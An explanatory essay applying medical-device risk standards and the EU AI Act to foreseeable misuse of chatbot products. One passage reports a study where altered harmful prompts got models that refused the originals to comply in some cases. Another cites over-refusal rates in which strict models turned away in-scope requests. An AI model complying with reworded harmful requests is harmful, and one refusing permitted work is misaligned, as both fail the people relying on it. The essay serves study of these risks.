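# Defining Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse for Products Built on General-Purpose AI

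## What reasonably foreseeable misuse means and why open-ended input makes it hard to define

In product safety, reasonably foreseeable misuse means use that a product's maker did not intend but could have predicted from the way people ordinarily behave, such as standing on a chair to reach a shelf. Makers who follow safety standards look for such uses before they sell a product and try to reduce the harm that could follow. Companies that sell products built on general-purpose AI now face the same task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A recipe helper, a shop's help desk and a talking toy can all run on the same model, which can do far more than the narrow stated purpose of each product.

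### The definition, part by part

Medical-device makers work from the definition in ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices. The 2019 edition defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a product or system "in a way not intended by the ...", where that use "can result from readily predictable human behaviour" (ISO, 2019). The previous edition, from 2007, did not define the term. ISO took the definition from a guide for writers of medical-device standards (ISO/IEC, 2019), which had adapted it from a general guide to product safety, replacing "supplier" with "manufacturer". The wording therefore comes mostly from outside medicine, and the European Union's AI Act defines the term similarly.

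The first half of the definition depends on what the maker intended. ISO bases the intended use on the maker's specifications, instructions and information, and it typically covers the medical condition, the patients, the kind of user, the setting and how the device works. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), a paper from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, adds labels and sales material to these sources. If the maker has supplied no such information, the intended use is whatever people would generally expect. Advertising therefore affects what counts as misuse. A company that sells a recipe chatbot with the line "ask me anything about food" will struggle to argue that a question about nut allergies was misuse.

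The second half depends on what people do, whether or not they should do it. ISO includes the behaviour of all types of users, lay and professional. CEN and CENELEC advise standards writers to judge predictability from past use of the same or similar products, accident information and knowledge of common human behaviour.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse can be deliberate or accidental. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, gives the example of a patient with a blood glucose meter who shares a lancet, the small needle that draws the blood, with family members, although the instructions limit each lancet to a single use. The patient shares it on purpose but means no harm, and a maker can easily predict that this will happen. An example of accidental misuse is a shopper who mistakes a supermarket's recipe assistant for its customer-service line and asks about a product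 recall.

### Malfunction, malicious use and off-label use

A malfunction is a failure of the product while someone is using it as the maker intended. If a user asks a recipe chatbot for a soup and the recipe includes a poisonous plant, the product has malfunctioned. If the user asks whether a mushroom from the garden is edible, and the maker offered the chatbot only for recipes, the request is outside the stated purpose whatever the chatbot answers. This is an off-purpose request, meaning one that the product can answer but that falls outside what the maker offered it for. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats advice of this kind as a separate risk. In its example, a user asks for treatment choices from an assistant that is meant to answer system configuration questions on a clinical research platform. The answer could breach regulatory limits or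 professional norms even if it is technically correct. Many harmful cases will involve both an off-purpose request and a wrong answer, and a maker who treats them purely as malfunctions will work on the answer's accuracy without asking whether the product should have given one.

Malicious use is harder to separate from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but none of these neatly covers a well-meaning person who relies on a product for something outside its purpose. CEN and CENELEC consider misuse reasonably foreseeable only if the person acts in good faith and the behaviour is lawful. They class use in bad faith, or use that the person knows to be unlawful, as abuse, which makers outside fields such as security can generally leave aside. ISO sets no such conditions. Its notes allow for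 intentional misuse and do not mention the law. A spiteful prank that many teenagers would readily try could therefore count as reasonably foreseeable misuse under ISO's wording but not under the European one. This difference matters little for a glucose meter but a good deal for a chatbot, since plenty of people enjoy finding out what they can make a chatbot say.

In off-label use, a doctor knowingly uses a product for patients outside its intended use, and takes responsibility for doing so, because not using it would carry the greater risk. A writer at the Johner Institute, answering a reader, called this a very specific type of reasonably foreseeable misuse. But off-label use presumes someone with the training to weigh the risk, which a person asking a recipe chatbot about a diabetic diet usually lacks.

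### Foreseeable, conceivable and foreseen

A misuse is conceivable if somebody can imagine it, but it is foreseeable only if ordinary behaviour could also lead to it. Many people equate the two, as the Johner Institute observes. Its example of a misuse that is conceivable but not foreseeable is a surgeon using a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental operations on the nervous system. "Foreseen" describes what a particular maker actually thought of. If a maker never considered that people might share lancets, the practice is unforeseen but still foreseeable, and its absence from the risk file is a gap in the analysis.

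There is no sharp line between predictable and unpredictable behaviour. The institute's rule of thumb is that an action should count as reasonably foreseeable if it has occurred once. This works tolerably for a device with a modest number of users and a handful of tasks. But a chatbot with a million users will receive some very strange requests in its first month, so the same rule would soon make nearly everything conceivable foreseeable. For such products, ISO's word "readily" is a better guide. Under that standard, an action is foreseeable if people in some recognisable situation would tend to do it, and one odd transcript is not enough to show that they would.

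### How a chatbot product fits together

A chatbot usually involves a model supplier, which trains the general-purpose model, and a deployer, which offers the finished product to users. The deployer may also have made the model. The US Food and Drug Administration observed in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that application developers are usually different entities from the developers of the underlying models.

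When a user types or speaks a message, the interface (an app, a web page, a microphone in a toy) passes it to the deployer's software. The software joins the message to the earlier turns of the conversation and to the system prompt, a block of written instructions that the user normally does not see. Some products also add documents retrieved from a database. The model generates a reply from all of this text. Filters may check the message before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user, and block either. The terms of use describe what the product is for but have no effect on what the model generates.

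A deployer that uses a supplier's model chooses the model and any extra filters, writes the system prompt and the terms, and designs the interface. It normally has no say in how the supplier trained the model and knows little about that training. According to the FDA, even the people who build such models typically cannot know everything in the training data. The model can also change after launch. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asks there how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to a model that another company supplies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

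The product's purpose also comes from the deployer. Boine and Rolnick (2023) pointed out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that GPT-3, one of the best language models of 2020, had no intended purpose, so it fit poorly with rules that start from one. The device standard sensibly gives the analysis to the manufacturer, which ISO defines as whoever is responsible for a device and makes it available under their own name, even if someone else designed and built it. By analogy, a shop that puts its brand on a recipe chatbot must work out how people will misuse it.

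Its main tool for narrowing the model is the system prompt. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote 21 such prompts to turn general models into assistants with a single job. Each prompt set out a role, the requests to answer, the requests to refuse, a stock reply for anything out of scope, and examples. They then gave each model 3,351 off-topic factual questions from an exam-style benchmark. In English, Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99.3% of them, Llama-3.3 (70B) 69.7% and the much smaller Llama-3.1 (8B) 25.5%. Strict models could also refuse legitimate requests. Mistral (24B) refused 99.9% of the off-topic questions but accepted only 73.1% of the in-scope ones. These are open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But exam questions are easy to recognise as off-topic, and it is much harder to decide whether a recipe chatbot should answer a user who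 asks why last night's dinner made them ill.

The maker of a glucose meter limits what it does by leaving functions out, but the deployer of a chatbot starts with a model that already has functions the deployer doesn't want used. The deployer writes instructions against using them, and those instructions work most of the time.

### Why nobody can list the inputs

Suppose a glucose meter has three buttons and ten screens. An analyst can list all thirty button-screen pairs and ask what happens if a tired user presses that button by mistake on that screen. The list won't include every misuse, such as sharing a lancet, which involves no button. But the tasks around the meter are also few: load a strip, prick a finger, apply the blood, read the number, and act on it.

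A recipe chatbot accepts any sentence, from any user, over any number of turns. Even if people wrote only ten-word messages and used only a thousand common words, they could write 1,000^10, or 10^30, different messages. If just one in a billion billion of these made sense, there would be a trillion sensible messages, and a tester who tried one every second would need more than 30,000 years. Three such messages in a row give 10^36 possible conversations. Even a complete list of inputs would not be enough to predict the outputs. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that generative AI tools may respond differently to similar prompts.

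Testing a sample of inputs is useful, but a model's behaviour on one sentence is an unreliable guide to its behaviour on the next. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) put 97 harmful requests from an existing benchmark to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both models refused more than 95%. The researchers then altered the requests in seven ways, which gave 1,836 new prompts, and looked for cases in which a model refused the original but complied with the altered version. Automated judges flagged 312 such cases, and human reviewers confirmed 19 of them. That is a low rate, and it reflects the weakness of automated judges as much as the behaviour of the models. Still, testing only the original requests would have recorded a pass in each of the 19 cases. Suppliers also train their models to refuse requests like these, but no supplier trains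 a model to refuse a harmless question about tax because one of its customers sells recipes.

Regulators have had the same difficulty. The FDA noted in 2024 that a chatbot taking free text may receive combinations of inputs that never came up in development, and that uncertainty about the limits of a device's output can make the bounds of its intended use hard to confirm. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported from an advisory meeting that Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA division that covers software reliability, gave open-ended inputs and outputs as a reason intended use is difficult to define. The 2026 discussion paper does not resolve this. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper does not cover how makers should construct their design inputs, the written requirements that determine the pass marks for testing, and says this question should arguably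 have come before any discussion of risk.

### Goals, states and forms of reliance

ISO's definition is based on predictable behaviour, and a developer can predict how people will behave without predicting the sentences they will type. A maker of glucose meters can foresee that family members might share a lancet without knowing what they will say to each other first. For a chatbot, the practical things to predict are the user's goal, the user's state, and how the user relies on the reply.

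A goal is what the person is trying to do, such as use up leftovers, find out whether yesterday's rice is still safe, lose weight quickly, or amuse a friend. Each goal can be worded in thousands of ways. Moshood and colleagues needed a similar unit, since their reviewers could count a failure only after deciding that the altered prompt kept the original's intent.

The same words can carry different risks depending on the user. "How little can I eat in a day?" may come from a curious cook, a child or someone with an eating disorder. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry greater risk than functions for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

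Reliance is what the user does with the reply. One person treats a suggestion as one idea among several, another follows it step by step, and a third acts on it instead of calling a doctor. The FDA's discussion paper grades a product's function by how independently it directs or takes action, and by how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. It also says a chatbot may become more directive during a conversation, so that a user who began by browsing ends up following instructions. The paper is non-binding and concerns medical devices, but a recipe chatbot can change in the same way, from suggesting dinner ideas to planning a week of meals for someone with kidney disease.

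Twelve goals, six user states and four forms of reliance make 288 combinations. A small team can review that many and rule out most of them quickly. The case for dividing up use this way rests on reasoning, not on a trial that compared it with alternatives. One weakness is that a model can treat two wordings of the same goal differently, so deployers still have to test several phrasings of every goal that could lead to serious harm.

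## How medical-device makers analyse use errors

Makers of medical devices look for misuse by breaking the use of a product into tasks and asking what people could do wrong at each one. The usual method comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical devices* (2015), better known as IEC 62366-1. It is the standard on usability engineering, which means designing a product around what people can do and are likely to do. The amended edition, *Medical devices* (2020), dealt with 22 issues in the text but did not fundamentally change the process.

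Makers use this process to find use errors. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result different from what the maker intended or the user expected. The term does not imply that the user is at fault. According to the IEC, use errors can come from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings, and the user may never notice the error. Failing to complete a task counts as a use error, but a device malfunction does not.

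The IEC defines the user interface as every means by which a person and a device interact, including displays, sounds, physical parts and the instructions that come with the device. By this definition, a chatbot's interface includes its replies as well as the text box, so the method applies to most of what a chatbot does.

### From use specification to final test

The maker begins with a use specification, which summarises who will use the device, on which patients, for what condition, in what surroundings, and how the device works. For a home glucose meter, the users are mostly people with diabetes, and some of them will have poor eyesight because of it. The surroundings include light and noise, and the 2020 amendment added social conditions such as stress and the length of a shift.

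The maker then identifies the features of the interface that could affect safety, and the use errors people could make with them. For example, someone could misread a digit on a small display. Next, the maker lists the known or foreseeable hazards (potential sources of harm) and the situations that would expose people to them.

Manufacturers use all of this to write hazard-related use scenarios. The IEC defines a use scenario as a specific sequence of tasks by a specific user in a specific environment, together with the device's response. It is hazard-related if it could lead to harm. "User misreads display" lacks the detail a scenario needs. In a fuller version, a seventy-year-old woman wakes at night, tests her blood in dim light, reads 56 mg/dl as 86 and goes back to bed, although 56 is low enough that she needs sugar at once. A scenario for a chatbot can describe the user's goal, state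 and reliance on the reply in as much detail, without specifying the exact words.

The maker next selects the scenarios for the final test, writes a specification for the interface and plans how to evaluate it. Formative evaluation takes place during design, usually several times, to find strengths, weaknesses and unanticipated use errors while changes are still easy to make. Summative evaluation comes at the end and should produce objective evidence that people can use the interface safely. IEC lets makers repeat the steps or change their order, and scale the effort to the complexity of the interface and the severity of the possible harm.

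If a maker completes the process, IEC presumes that the device's usability is acceptable for safety unless objective evidence shows otherwise. That evidence can come from use after the device goes on sale.

### Perception, cognition and action

The FDA publishes its own guidance on this work, which Americans usually call human factors engineering. The current version, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), replaced the 2016 text of the same title in August 2026. Research Collective, a human-factors firm, reports that the new version updates definitions, shortens the section on documentation, and removes a report template. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's core expectations have not changed, so the older text is still a good guide to how the analysis works.

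The FDA's 2016 text divides the use of a hand-held glucose meter into seven tasks, with separate tasks for reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do next. For each task, the analyst asks what errors users might make and in what circumstances, what harm could follow, and how to make the errors less frequent or the harm less severe.

The analyst then divides each task into perception (taking in information), cognition (making sense of it) and action (responding to it). The woman who misread her meter at night failed at perception. Another user might see the 56 clearly but believe that any number under 100 is healthy, which is a failure of cognition. A third might understand the reading but have hands too shaky to open a carton of juice, which is a failure of action. Analysts separate these causes because a fix for one may not help with the others, as a brighter display would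 help only the woman who misread the number.

Using a chatbot also involves few tasks. The user types a message, reads the reply, interprets it and acts. But when someone asks a chatbot whether 56 is low, the chatbot interprets the number and often suggests what to do next, so the user has fewer chances to catch a mistake. Many of the errors worth analysing will then involve what the user leaves out of the question and how far they trust the answer.

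### Critical tasks and test groups

The FDA asks device makers to identify critical tasks, which are those that would or could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. The Johner Institute observes that these tasks largely correspond to the IEC's hazard-related use scenarios. The FDA ranks them by the severity of the harm and gives little weight to probability, because the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine and many errors are found only by watching people use the device. The same approach suits a new chatbot, because its deployer can't know before launch how often people will ask it about medication.

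Analysts can work forward from each user action to the harm it might cause (failure mode and effects analysis) or backward from a harm to its possible causes (fault tree analysis). They also collect known problems with similar products from complaint files, training and sales staff, journal articles, and public databases of incidents and recalls. The FDA does not consider these methods enough, because use errors often surprise analysts. It also wants makers to watch people carry out realistic tasks under simulated conditions.

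The results go into a table called a use-related risk analysis. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a presentation by two members of the FDA's human factors team, describes it as a document that makers update as they discover new risks. Each row records a task, a possible use error, the hazardous situation, the potential harm and its severity. Fiala and Maiorana show that the row also records whether the task is critical, how the maker controls the risk, and how the maker will check that the control works.

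The final test, which the FDA calls human factors validation, must cover every critical task. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, which is better suited to finding common errors than rare ones. Children and adults are distinct groups, as are health professionals and lay people. The maker's own employees can't normally take part. Participants use the final design without coaching, and they don't think aloud, because people don't do that at home. If they make serious errors and the maker proposes a clearer warning, it has to supply data showing that the new warning works.

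The FDA acknowledges that people differ in unlimited ways, so it tells device makers to concentrate on differences that could affect how people use the device. A toy company could reasonably test 15 children and 15 parents, but the users of a general assistant include teenagers, nurses, people with dementia and people in a mental-health crisis. It would be unethical to recruit people in crisis to see whether a chatbot harms them. When a situation is too dangerous to simulate, the FDA allows device makers to study it by analysis instead. Some of the most serious chatbot scenarios will be too dangerous to simulate.

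### The order of risk controls

IEC says makers should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures, and then provide information for safety and, where appropriate, training. The FDA gives examples of each. A connector that fits only the correct part is inherently safe because it makes the wrong connection impossible. A warning screen that appears before the device will proceed is a protective measure. A caution in the manual is information for safety. Information and training rank last because the manual may be out of reach when the user needs it and people forget their training.

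IEC also requires the maker to establish that the intended users, in the intended surroundings, can perceive information for safety, understand it and use it to operate the device correctly. A sentence deep in a chatbot's terms of use would probably fail the perception requirement, since few users will ever see it.

A deployer can apply the same order to a chatbot. Replacing free text with a fixed menu of recipes would be a safe design, although it would remove much of the reason for using a chatbot. Filters, age checks and limits on conversation length are protective measures, while disclaimers are information. A system prompt is probably also a protective measure, because it acts on the product rather than the user, but models don't always follow it.

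### How the types of use fit together

IEC divides use into normal and abnormal. Normal use includes both correct use and use errors, so a person can make a dangerous mistake while using the device normally. Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission that both violates normal use and is beyond any further reasonable control through the interface. IEC gives recklessness, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information as examples.

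ISO 14971 treats misuse as reasonably foreseeable if it could result from readily predictable behaviour, and does not use these categories. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted ISO's guide to applying the standard without changes as *Medical Devices* (2023). According to the guide, reasonably foreseeable misuse can be a use error, intentional misuse, or intentional use for some other purpose. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

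| Type of use | Example | Reasonably foreseeable misuse (ISO 14971)? | Controlled under IEC 62366-1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use | A patient tests her blood as the leaflet describes | No | Yes |
| Use error | A patient enters a reading in the wrong unit | Yes, if readily predictable | Yes |
| Foreseeable abnormal use | A patient understands a warning against reuse and ignores it | Yes | No |
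| Unforeseeable abnormal use | A surgeon tries a general-purpose scalpel in experimental neurosurgery | No | No |

IEC 62366-1 and ISO 14971 differ most over foreseeable abnormal use. Makers can identify it with the usability process in IEC 62366-1, but assessing and reducing the risk falls under ISO 14971. According to the Johner Institute, IEC 62366-1 is based on a "good user", who forgets, overlooks or misunderstands things, while ISO 14971 also covers the "bad user", who knowingly ignores instructions or skips required training.

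Agarwal (2023) observes in *ISO 14971 Fundamentals* that device makers commonly rely on IEC 62366-1 to deal with foreseeable misuse, although it covers only use errors. Agarwal calls the result a significant gap and gives the example of surgical mesh. The FDA warned that surgeons were increasingly using mesh in breast surgery, for which the agency had not cleared or approved any mesh product. These surgeons had not misread a label, so a clearer label would have made little difference. Many off-purpose requests to AI products are similar. Someone who asks a recipe chatbot about a drug interaction may know that it is meant for recipes and ask because it answers. A deployer that looked only for confused users would leave this person out of its analysis.

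### "Beyond any further reasonable means"

An act counts as abnormal use only if the maker had no reasonable way to prevent it, so the same act, done with the same intention, can be abnormal with one maker's device and not with another's. The Johner Institute writes that the reason for this condition "remains a secret of the standards committees", but suggests that they may have had in mind the ultimate responsibility of the user, or of the hospital that bought the device. Overall, it judges that the two standards are not well aligned.

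An article on the website of Medtec China, a medical-device trade exhibition, criticised the 2015 standard for leaving a gap between normal and abnormal use. In one example, a patient's relative changes a ventilator's settings, knowing that only a technologist should do so. This falls outside normal use because she knowingly breaks the rules, and outside abnormal use because the maker could have prevented it with a login. The article warned that makers might treat such acts as outside their responsibility.

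IEC partly answers this criticism in a note to the definition, which classes an intended but erroneous action as a use error if it is not abnormal use. The relative's action fits the definition of a use error fairly well because it leads to a result the maker did not intend. It fits less well with IEC's definition of normal use as operation according to the instructions, since use errors are supposed to be part of normal use. The criticism is therefore right about the wording, but a maker that reads the notes has little excuse for ignoring the relative's action.

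The Medtec China article proposed dropping the term "normal use" and limiting abnormal use to abuse, which would have brought IEC closer to the FDA's 2016 definition. The FDA has since moved towards IEC, and the two bodies now agree, although the difficulty remains. According to Research Collective, the FDA's August 2026 definition of abnormal use covers any conscious, deliberate violation of normal use that is beyond further reasonable control through the interface.

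The condition is defensible as a rule about responsibility, because it stops a maker from dismissing a deliberate act as the user's fault while a reasonable control is still available. As a way of sorting cases, it is somewhat circular, because the maker has to decide which controls are reasonable before it knows whether the act belongs in the analysis. A maker that wants less work can call every control unreasonable. IEC partly addresses this by adding that the maker must still consider controls outside the interface when use is abnormal.

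The condition is hard to meet for chatbots, because deployers can change them quickly and easily. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, add a filter within weeks and send both to every user at once, whereas a device maker may have to redesign a part and recall stock. Few deliberate acts will therefore be beyond all further control when a deployer first discovers them. At some point, though, a user who rewords a request fifty times to get round every safeguard has gone beyond what a deployer can reasonably prevent through the interface.

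### A glucose reading in the wrong unit

Laboratories and meters report blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) or millimoles per litre (mmol/l), depending on the country. One mmol/l is about 18 mg/dl. The Johner Institute mentions a user who enters a value in mmol/l where the software expects mg/dl. Suppose the software is an app that suggests insulin doses. The user's meter shows 12 mmol/l, which is too high (about 216 mg/dl), and she types 12. The app treats this as 12 mg/dl, a dangerously low value, and tells her to eat sugar and skip her insulin, so her glucose rises further.

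This is a use error, since she meant to enter the reading correctly and the result was not what she or the maker wanted. She may not have seen the unit beside the field, which is an error of perception. She may have seen it but not known that the two units differ, which is an error of cognition. Or she may have meant to switch units and tapped the wrong button. The first version of the IEC standard, from 2007, sorted errors by cause, and the Johner Institute recalls that people often argued in cases like this one over whether the user had been inattentive or ignorant. IEC dropped the categories in 2015. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because a larger label won't help someone who doesn't know what the label means.

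The best control is to have the meter send the reading and its unit to the app, so that nobody types anything. The next best is a range check. Many meters report values from 20 to 600 mg/dl, or about 1.1 to 33.3 mmol/l, so an app that expects mg/dl can reject anything below 20. This would catch the 12 but not a 25, which could mean 25 mg/dl or 25 mmol/l (about 450 mg/dl). Both are emergencies that need opposite treatment, so for entries between 20 and 33 the app would have to ask which unit the user means. In the final test, the maker could hand participants a meter that shows mmol/l and watch what they type.

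The same error can occur in a chatbot. A user writes "my sugar is 25, what should I do?" without giving a unit. The deployer has no field to label or range to enforce, but it can foresee the omission. It can instruct the model to ask for the unit before giving any advice, then test several wordings to see how reliably the model does so.

### A shared lancet

The patient who shares a single-use lancet with his family is a harder case. ISO's guide, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, gives a similar example. The maker of a single-use device predicts that some people will reuse it, so the maker adds warnings that explain the possible harm. Usability evaluation shows that users understand the correct use and the risk, but that some are likely to reuse the device anyway.

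The guide says this intentional reuse can count as abnormal use, which puts it outside the usability process. But the maker has just shown that the behaviour is predictable, so it is also reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker must assess the risk under ISO 14971 and may need controls outside the interface. The Johner Institute reaches the same conclusion about the shared lancet, and adds that IEC 62366-1 does not require the maker to write a use scenario for it.

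A better control already exists in the lancet Fiala and Maiorana describe, which has a spring-loaded blade that retracts permanently after one use. The patient can still hand it to his brother, but it won't draw blood again. The blade is part of what the user handles, so it arguably belongs to the interface as IEC defines it. If so, once such blades are available at a reasonable price, sharing an ordinary lancet is no longer beyond further reasonable control and stops being abnormal use, even though the patient's behaviour hasn't changed.

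For this reason, a maker should not use the label "abnormal" to decide what to analyse. It is more useful to follow the order of work in ISO's example, where the maker predicted the behaviour, tried a warning, found that people understood but ignored it, and kept looking for a control. A deployer that finds users clicking past a disclaimer is in much the same position.

### Interfaces of unknown provenance

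IEC 62366-1 also covers products whose makers did not follow the process from the beginning. A user interface of unknown provenance is a previously developed interface, or part of one, that lacks adequate records of the usability process. Annex C, which is binding, gives a shorter procedure for these interfaces. The maker writes a use specification, reviews information about the product's use after sale, identifies hazards related to usability, applies risk controls, and evaluates the remaining risk. ISO's guide has a comparable annex for components designed without using ISO 14971.

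A bought-in model resembles such an interface. Its supplier built it before the deployer's product existed, and the deployer has no record of how the supplier studied the errors that the product's users might make. The supplier could hardly have studied them, since it didn't know that a supermarket would turn the model into a recipe helper. The supplier's documentation may describe general tests, but these can't replace an analysis of the product. The term "component of unknown provenance" can cover both cases, although it applies to a model only by analogy, since IEC did not write the annex with models in mind.

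The analogy is weakest where Annex C depends on experience. An old infusion-pump screen may have years of complaints on record, and it still behaves as it did when they were made. A model may be a few weeks old, may respond differently to similar prompts, and may change when the supplier updates it. The closest substitute is the record of other products built on the same model or similar ones. The steps of Annex C do not include formative or summative evaluation, which is reasonable for an interface with a long record, but a deployer with a new model should still test it. IEC lists an interface of unknown provenance among the factors that can affect how much effort a maker puts into the process.

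The shorter procedure also applies only to the part that came from elsewhere. The deployer itself writes the system prompt, screens, disclaimers and advertising, and can put all of these through the full process.

### Five questions for a chatbot case

The device method needs some adapting to work for chatbot incidents. IEC's hazard-related use scenarios exclude device failures unless a use error caused them, but many chatbot incidents involve both an unwise request and a bad reply. The following five questions are one possible adaptation. They draw on IEC 62366-1 and ISO 14971 but appear in neither and have no official standing.

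1. What use was stated? The answer should come from the terms, documentation, screens and advertising as they stood at the time. If the terms forbid something that the advertising encourages, the answer should include both.

2. Which type of use occurred? The user's behaviour may have been correct use, a use error or abnormal use, and for abnormal use one should also ask whether it was foreseeable. Whether the chatbot malfunctioned is a separate matter. Where the evidence does not reveal what the user knew or meant, the type stays uncertain.

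3. What evidence existed beforehand? Earlier incidents, complaints, published research and the deployer's own tests all count, including evidence about similar products. Anything that came to light only after the harm does not.

4. Which control was within the deployer's reach? One should go through the possibilities in IEC's order, from design to protective measures to information. A deployer that buys its model can't retrain it, but it can choose a different model, restrict what users can do, add filters, or delay the launch. The answer may also change the answer to question 2, since a deliberate act is not abnormal if a reasonable interface control was available.

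5. Would the method have listed the scenario? This question is the most vulnerable to hindsight, because almost any accident seems predictable to someone who knows how it ended. A "yes" should therefore name the step that would have produced the scenario and the earlier evidence, or the ordinary task, that would have led an analyst to it. A team that listed what people do with food would soon reach a user with a mushroom from the garden. It would be much less likely to list a user who asks for a recipe in the form of a poem and takes a metaphor for an ingredient.

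## How European Union law draws the line

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company's description of its product separates use from misuse. It also determines whether most of the Act's safety duties apply, because those duties depend on what the product is for. Advertising is part of that description, so a company should review its advertising first when working out how much misuse it must plan for.

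### Two definitions and three duties

Article 3(12) of the Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from that purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

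The second definition is somewhat circular, since it defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. A recital (one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law) returns to ISO's phrase "readily predictable human behaviour". The definition's reference to other systems has no equivalent in ISO 14971. It could cover a customer's AI agent that questions a shop's chatbot thousands of times in search of a discount, even though no person typed the messages.

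The Act's duties on foreseeable misuse fall mainly on makers of high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. It is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and credit. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

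Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applications to help recruiters decide whom to interview. The company can predict that some recruiters will reject everyone below a certain score without reading the applications, and that some managers will use old scores to choose staff for promotion. Three articles of the Act require it to do something about this:

- Article 9 requires the company to estimate and evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use.
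- Article 13 requires instructions that describe known or foreseeable circumstances, in either kind of use, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the tool effectively, so as to prevent or minimise the risks of both. The overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The tool could, for example, hide each score until the recruiter has opened the application.

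Article 9 is inconsistent about what should follow the evaluation. One point calls for measures against the risks of intended use but leaves out misuse. A later paragraph calls for the provider to reduce all the risks it has evaluated, starting with design, in the same order as IEC 62366-1. The later paragraph is the better guide, since there would be little reason to make a provider evaluate the risks of misuse and then let it do nothing about them.

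Under the recital, however, a provider does not have to train a system further specifically to address foreseeable misuse, although the Act encourages it to consider doing so. This suits a company that bought its model from another developer and can't retrain it.

A recipe chatbot is not high-risk, so none of these three articles applies to it. Its maker must let people know they are dealing with an AI system and obey the Act's prohibitions, but the Act does not require the maker to consider users who ask about mushrooms. For most consumer chatbots, the more important rules on misuse are in other laws.

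### Providers and deployers

The Act defines its two main roles, provider and deployer, differently from everyday usage. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A supermarket that offers customers a recipe chatbot under its own brand would ordinarily be called a deployer, but under the Act it is usually a provider, even though another company made the model. An employer that buys a finished tool to screen applicants is a deployer under the Act. A customer who asks for a soup recipe at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

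A company can also become a provider of a high-risk system without having made it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarises the three ways this can happen under Article 25(1). A company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, if it substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk, or if it changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. The third route explicitly covers general-purpose AI systems. A recruitment agency that writes a system prompt to make a general assistant rank candidates, then sells the result to employers, would fairly clearly become a provider this way.

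In July 2026 the EU amended Article 25 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. When a company becomes a provider under Article 25, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must share enough technical documentation with the new provider, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This information and access would fill some of the gaps that make a bought-in model a component of unknown provenance.

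But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An agency that ignores such a notice takes on all the duties of a high-risk provider but has the weakest claim to the information it needs to meet them. Another paragraph of Article 25, which has no similar exception, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing on information and technical access. A supplier that wants no high-risk customers can still decline to sign.

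### The Commission's draft guidelines

Misuse is hardest to distinguish from intended purpose when a product has no single purpose. The draft guidelines address this case in three consecutive paragraphs.

Paragraph 10 restates the Act's position that foreseeable misuse is, by definition, use outside the intended purpose. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's envisaged use and functions unambiguously, including each context if there are several. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system with many purposes as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The European Commission adds that this applies in particular where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

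Under paragraph 12, excluding a use in the terms of service is also not enough if the provider's examples, positioning or overall presentation promote that use. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials.

Paragraphs 10 and 12 can be reconciled if foreseeability alone does not decide whether a use is intended. One puts foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, while the other uses foreseeability as a reason to put a use inside it. On this reading, a foreseeable high-risk use of a broadly presented system, such as a general-purpose product, is intended unless the provider has consistently ruled it out, in which case it is misuse.

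This changes the significance of some evidence, such as usage data. If a company learns from its data that thousands of customers use its assistant to rank job applicants, a device maker in its position would record this as a predictable misuse and look for a control. Under paragraph 12, the same data make it harder for the company to deny that ranking applicants is part of the assistant's purpose, unless the company's materials exclude that use.

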